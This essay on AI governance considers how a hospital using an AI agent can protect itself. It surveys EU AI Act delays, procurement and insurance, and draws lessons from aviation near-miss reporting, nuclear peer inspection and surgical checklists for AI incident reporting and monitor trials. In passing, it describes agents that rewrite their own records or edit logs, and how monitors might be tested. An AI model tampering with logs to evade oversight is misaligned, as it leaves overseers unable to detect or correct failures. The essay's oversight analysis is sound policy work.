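The criticism is partly unfair, because NIST, NSA and CISA say the practices may apply to companies that deploy agents. They also advise labs to set up a channel for reports from affected third parties and to coordinate with them. But this advice is about what a lab should do for those third parties, and it says little about how one of them, such as a hospital, can protect itself.

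The commentary's more useful point is that the practices' list of what to monitor leaves out the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses. The hospital can monitor those itself, and an agent that rewrites its own records can't easily change a log that another system keeps. The commentary also notes that the practices' advice on revoking credentials covers only those the lab controls. If the assistant had left a working access token in the hospital's systems, the hospital would have to find it.

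Mitiga sells help with this kind of security problem, so its co-founder has an interest in persuading customers that they are exposed. The advice to keep independent logs is still sound, and a hospital could follow it with tools it already owns.

### What Europe postponed

EU law will eventually give the hospital rights of its own. According to a European Commission FAQ, a provider of a high-risk AI system will have to keep logs, allow for human oversight and give instructions to the organisations that use the system. These duties would require the software company to give the hospital information, which Article 53 does not. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, has postponed them.

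Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028. What the hospital can expect therefore depends on what its assistant does:

| The assistant's job | High-risk duties start |
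|---|---|
| Drafting letters and booking routine appointments | Probably never |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | 2 December 2027 |
| Working as part of a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections also set duties for the hospital, including keeping the system's logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough to cover Google's four-month delay.

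The amendments do not postpone the labs' duties under Article 53, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The AI Act therefore already entitles the software company to information about the model, but it won't require the company to give the hospital instructions or build in logging until the later dates. Medical device and privacy laws still apply, though neither was written with AI agents in mind.

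The delay was defensible because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and companies might otherwise have spent a lot of money on systems that turned out not to meet them. But the delay also gives vendors an incentive to sell early. The duties generally apply to a system already on the market only if its provider later changes it significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a 2030 deadline. A private hospital that buys an assistant in 2027 could use it for years without ever benefiting from the rules.

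### Can contracts and insurance do the job?

A public hospital can write the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems into its contracts before they take effect in December 2027. In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the Commission published model clauses for buying AI, including a version based on those requirements. It is unclear how many buyers have added the requirements to their contracts.

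A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directs US federal agencies to obtain certain items when they buy a large language model, including the acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report problems. This is good evidence that a big customer can make vendors disclose information. But the memorandum's main purpose is to keep political bias out of the models' answers, and a vendor could comply without disclosing how well its monitors work.

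The documents a buyer asks for may be too old to be useful. Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions*, which is about technology in general, observes that buyers routinely accept security reports that may be months or years old by the time a deal closes. Labs update models far more often than that, so the hospital would do better to ask for notice of each change to the model or its filters than for more documents at the start.

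Buyers' bargaining power is the main limit on which safeguards reach products. A government can refuse to buy, but a single hospital can't negotiate with a frontier lab, and its software supplier has probably accepted the lab's standard terms. If the lab hasn't promised to notify the supplier of incidents, the supplier can't promise to notify the hospital. Hospitals that buy together would have a better chance of changing those terms.

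Insurers could in principle demand better terms on behalf of thousands of customers. In a personal essay, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) says that insurers paid for Lloyd's Register to inspect ships and, from 1894, for Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices, well before governments regulated either. But an insurer that covers a hospital's AI assistant has no right to inspect the lab's filters the way an inspector could examine a ship's hull.

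The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering cover, developed by Armilla, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example. Someone has to measure the tool's performance at the start, so such a policy creates a reason to produce figures that Annex XII doesn't require. But in November 2025 the same newspaper reported that three other insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

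Insurers' caution makes sense when many products depend on the same model. If each of 1,000 insured hospitals has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the failures all come from faults in one shared model that affect every hospital at once, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs far more money in reserve and will either charge for it or refuse the business. It would also have a strong reason to ask the lab for early warning of a fault, though no insurer appears to have obtained such a promise from a frontier lab.

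## What do aviation, nuclear power and surgery show about spreading a safety gain?

The owners of America's nuclear power plants let their insurer read their inspection reports, and no AI insurer seems to have obtained similar information. Other industries have also found ways to make one organisation's safety gain or failure useful to the rest. A pilot's near miss can lead the authorities to correct a chart that every airline uses, and hospitals around the world adopted a surgical checklist after eight hospitals tried it.

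Writers on AI governance often compare AI with older industries. Bommasani and colleagues used examples from consumer products and energy to support "trust but verify", and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* looked at nine industries. Such comparisons are more useful the more AI resembles the older industry. Only a few firms build frontier models, they compete fiercely, their systems change every few months, and there is no agreed measure of the harm those systems do.

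### How one pilot's near miss reaches the others

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

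The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to trust the programme because the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976.

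FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explain what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else tells NASA about a mistake or a hazard.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names left in.
3. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation with the power to act.
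4. For reports that need fuller analysis, an analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, keeps no copy of it and destroys the original report.
6. The most useful reports go into a public database without names, and a monthly newsletter prints extracts.

The strip comes back with a date stamp, so it also serves as a receipt. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot can use the receipt to avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection applies only if the pilot reported within 10 days, had no other violation in the previous five years, and broke the rule unintentionally. It doesn't cover violations that involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA can still pursue a violation it learns about from another source, but it can't use the report as evidence. Some have proposed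 a similar, narrow safe harbour for AI incident reports.

NASA can't fix anything itself, so the system works only if the recipients of its alerts respond. In one case from 2023, NASA warned that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a radio beacon. An FAA office confirmed the mismatch, told the Chicago control centre and arranged a correction. Pilots at every airline that used the chart benefited, whether or not they heard about the report.

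### What the reports can't do

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports enter the database.

These numbers are a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA doesn't investigate most reports, and people choose whether to send one, so the FAA advises against using the data for trends in general. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded flights. It could also rise because an airline encouraged its staff to report more. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, so the evidence for ASRS is a long list of corrected hazards.

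A warning can also reach an authority that doesn't act on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, almost 13 a day, when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport. According to FlightGlobal, the board's chair said the records came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that local controllers had recommended changes and the FAA had not acted on them.

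Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks an AI reporting system uncovers, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. The collision is a reason for caution, because the FAA had designed the helicopter routes and could have changed them, but it needed a routine that made someone look at the data and decide whether to do so. An AI reporting system could require whoever receives an alert to reply within, say, 30 days with either a planned change or a reason for making none.

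### Would the aviation model work for AI?

AI looks much like aviation in 1974 in three respects. It has many near misses, and the same hazard can appear at several labs, as it did when the contractor Irregular gave more than one of them a faulty test environment. Staff who see failures may also be afraid to report them.

A pilot worries about losing a licence, and the government can promise not to take it away. An AI engineer, though, has no licence to lose and worries about her employer instead. A regulator's waiver doesn't help with that, so she depends much more on anonymity, which is also harder to provide. ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026, enough to make any one reporter hard to identify. At a frontier lab, a description of an unusual break-in might point to the handful of people who knew about it, so an AI version of ASRS would have to publish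 much less detail.

Models change quickly, so an alert about a fault in one may soon be out of date. The fault may disappear with the next version or come back in another form, whereas a wrong chart stays wrong until somebody corrects it. Alerts about things that labs keep from one model to the next, such as test environments, package stores and logs that agents can edit, would stay useful for longer.

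CAISI, the US testing centre, is probably the closest thing AI has to NASA in aviation safety reporting, since it has technical staff and can't fine anyone. But its reported ties to the White House could make labs' staff reluctant to trust it, and the FAA had NASA collect the reports to avoid this kind of distrust.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

America's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because they reasoned that an accident at one company's plant would hurt all of them. Every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. INPO gives its own account of its work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),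 published in May 2026.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review and a shorter visit. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who watch crews deal with simulated emergencies and look at maintenance, training, radiation protection and managers' attitudes. Many of the inspectors work at other plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan or liaison from elsewhere. These people take home what they learn, so the inspections spread good practice.

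INPO gives each plant an overall rating from 1 to 5 and presents the result to the utility's chief executive. A weak plant gets more visits and help. If the utility doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's board, and INPO can suspend the company's membership.

The rating also affects what the utility pays for insurance. Members have told INPO to give its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, their collective insurer. When an engineer's criticism raises the premium, a chief executive who might otherwise ignore it has a financial reason to take it seriously.

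The NRC sets and enforces the legal minimum, and INPO pushes its members to exceed it. The two share some data, and NRC staff may watch some inspections if the utility agrees. If INPO finds that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the utility to report the violation, and makes sure the NRC is told if the utility doesn't report it. INPO can therefore offer its members privacy without promising to hide violations.

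### Is INPO's secrecy worth it?

The median American nuclear plant can produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents at these plants are near their lowest levels ever. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

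INPO very likely contributed to this, but nobody can reliably say how much, because every US operator belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare them with. NEI, the industry's own lobby group, credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and better use of risk analysis as well as INPO in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Two decades of inspections also did not prevent a serious near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

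Outsiders find INPO's work hard to judge because it keeps its ratings and reports confidential. Members may not distribute them and should avoid using them in lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they know the reports are confidential. Confidentiality also means that people who live near a plant can't find out its rating, and outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors are too lenient with their colleagues. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public.

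The secrecy is easier to defend when a regulator does its own inspections, but Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce them. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of the agency's changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and he calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right, but INPO's results so far come from a period when the NRC was inspecting too.

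### Could AI labs have an INPO?

INPO has 22 members, and there are no more AI labs than that, which makes a scheme like this practical. As in nuclear power, much of the expertise is inside the companies. Money shouldn't be an obstacle either, because INPO spends about $110 million a year, a small part of what a large lab earns.

AI labs are less afraid than nuclear companies that one company's accident will harm them all. A nuclear accident anywhere can turn the public against every plant. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close its reactors. After an AI incident, customers may just move to a rival lab. A very large AI disaster would probably change this, but the body could help prevent such a disaster only if labs formed it beforehand.

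Competition also makes peer inspection awkward for AI labs. INPO says its members still share lessons even where they now compete, but an engineer who sees how a rival nuclear plant maintains its pumps learns little that would win customers. An engineer who saw another AI lab's training methods could learn a great deal. AI labs would probably need independent inspectors, and would then lose the benefit of having their own staff bring back good practices from other labs. As a compromise, rival engineers could inspect only sandboxes and monitors, which reveal less about how a lab improves its models.

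The inspectors would also need figures they could compare across labs. Nuclear plants all count emergency shutdowns, radiation doses and hours of lost output in much the same way. INPO noticed when shutdowns rose in late 2023 and took steps to reverse the trend. AI labs have no such figures, so a rating from 1 to 5 would depend heavily on the inspectors' judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, which has no known inspections or ratings, would have to change a good deal to fill this role.

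Voluntary safety schemes can struggle to recruit new companies, as has happened recently in nuclear power. Nine companies are taking part in a US government pilot for new kinds of reactor, and by April 2026 only one of them had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. AI has new entrants too, and some existing developers, including xAI, are outside the Forum. An AI regulator could give these companies a reason to join by inspecting non-members more often.

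### A checklist in eight hospitals and in 101

Hospitals have tried to spread a safety gain in another way, by getting everybody to adopt the same practice. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and that no instrument is missing.

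*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Many other hospitals then adopted it. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied what followed.

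| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |

The Ontario result leaves a modest benefit from checklists quite possible, since its margin of error runs from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%. But it rules out an effect in Ontario as large as the one in the first study. At the old death rate, the 106,370 later operations would have led to about 755 deaths. The same proportional fall as in the eight hospitals would have cut this to about 400, while the actual rate corresponds to about 690.

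One explanation is that staff in Ontario's hospitals were not really using the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert, called this likely in an editorial published with the Ontario study. The hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but they were reporting on themselves. In the eight hospitals, local teams had trained the staff and researchers had tracked what they did.

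Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals were already safer, so there were fewer deaths for the checklist to prevent. This probably explains part of the difference. In the richer hospitals of the first study, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. But that is still a fall of a third, and the same proportional fall in Ontario would have brought its rate to 0.47%.

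The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so something else might have improved at the same time, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. The share of patients who got all six basic safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%, which seems a small change to have nearly halved the number of deaths.

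Poor use of the checklist and an inflated first result both seem likely to have contributed. Neither study can show how much each did, because Urbach and colleagues had no independent records of how staff used the checklist.

### What a mandate for AI would need

The spread of weak safety frameworks suggests that the conditions that made Ontario's result possible also exist in AI. A law that required every lab to run a monitor on its agents could have the same result if labs reported only that the monitor was on.

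AI lacks the conditions that let researchers discover the problem in surgery. Hospitals all record deaths in the same way, whether or not they use a checklist, and Ontario's surgeons performed more than 100,000 operations in three months. Serious AI incidents are rare, labs often don't notice them, and companies count them differently. Models also change so quickly that a lab's results before and after a new rule might come from two different systems.

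A staggered start would help with some of this. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the surgical checklist at two Norwegian hospitals, starting different specialties at different times in random order so that they always had a comparison group. They found fewer complications, but no significant fall in deaths across the two hospitals together. A lab could similarly test a new monitor by switching it on in some randomly chosen workloads a month before the others. Since real incidents would be too rare to count, the lab could plant the same number of harmless test intrusions in every workload and compare how many its staff caught. A regulator could ask two or three labs to run such a trial before requiring the monitor at every lab. It could also have an outsider plant the intrusions, so that the staff who run the monitor don't know what to look for.
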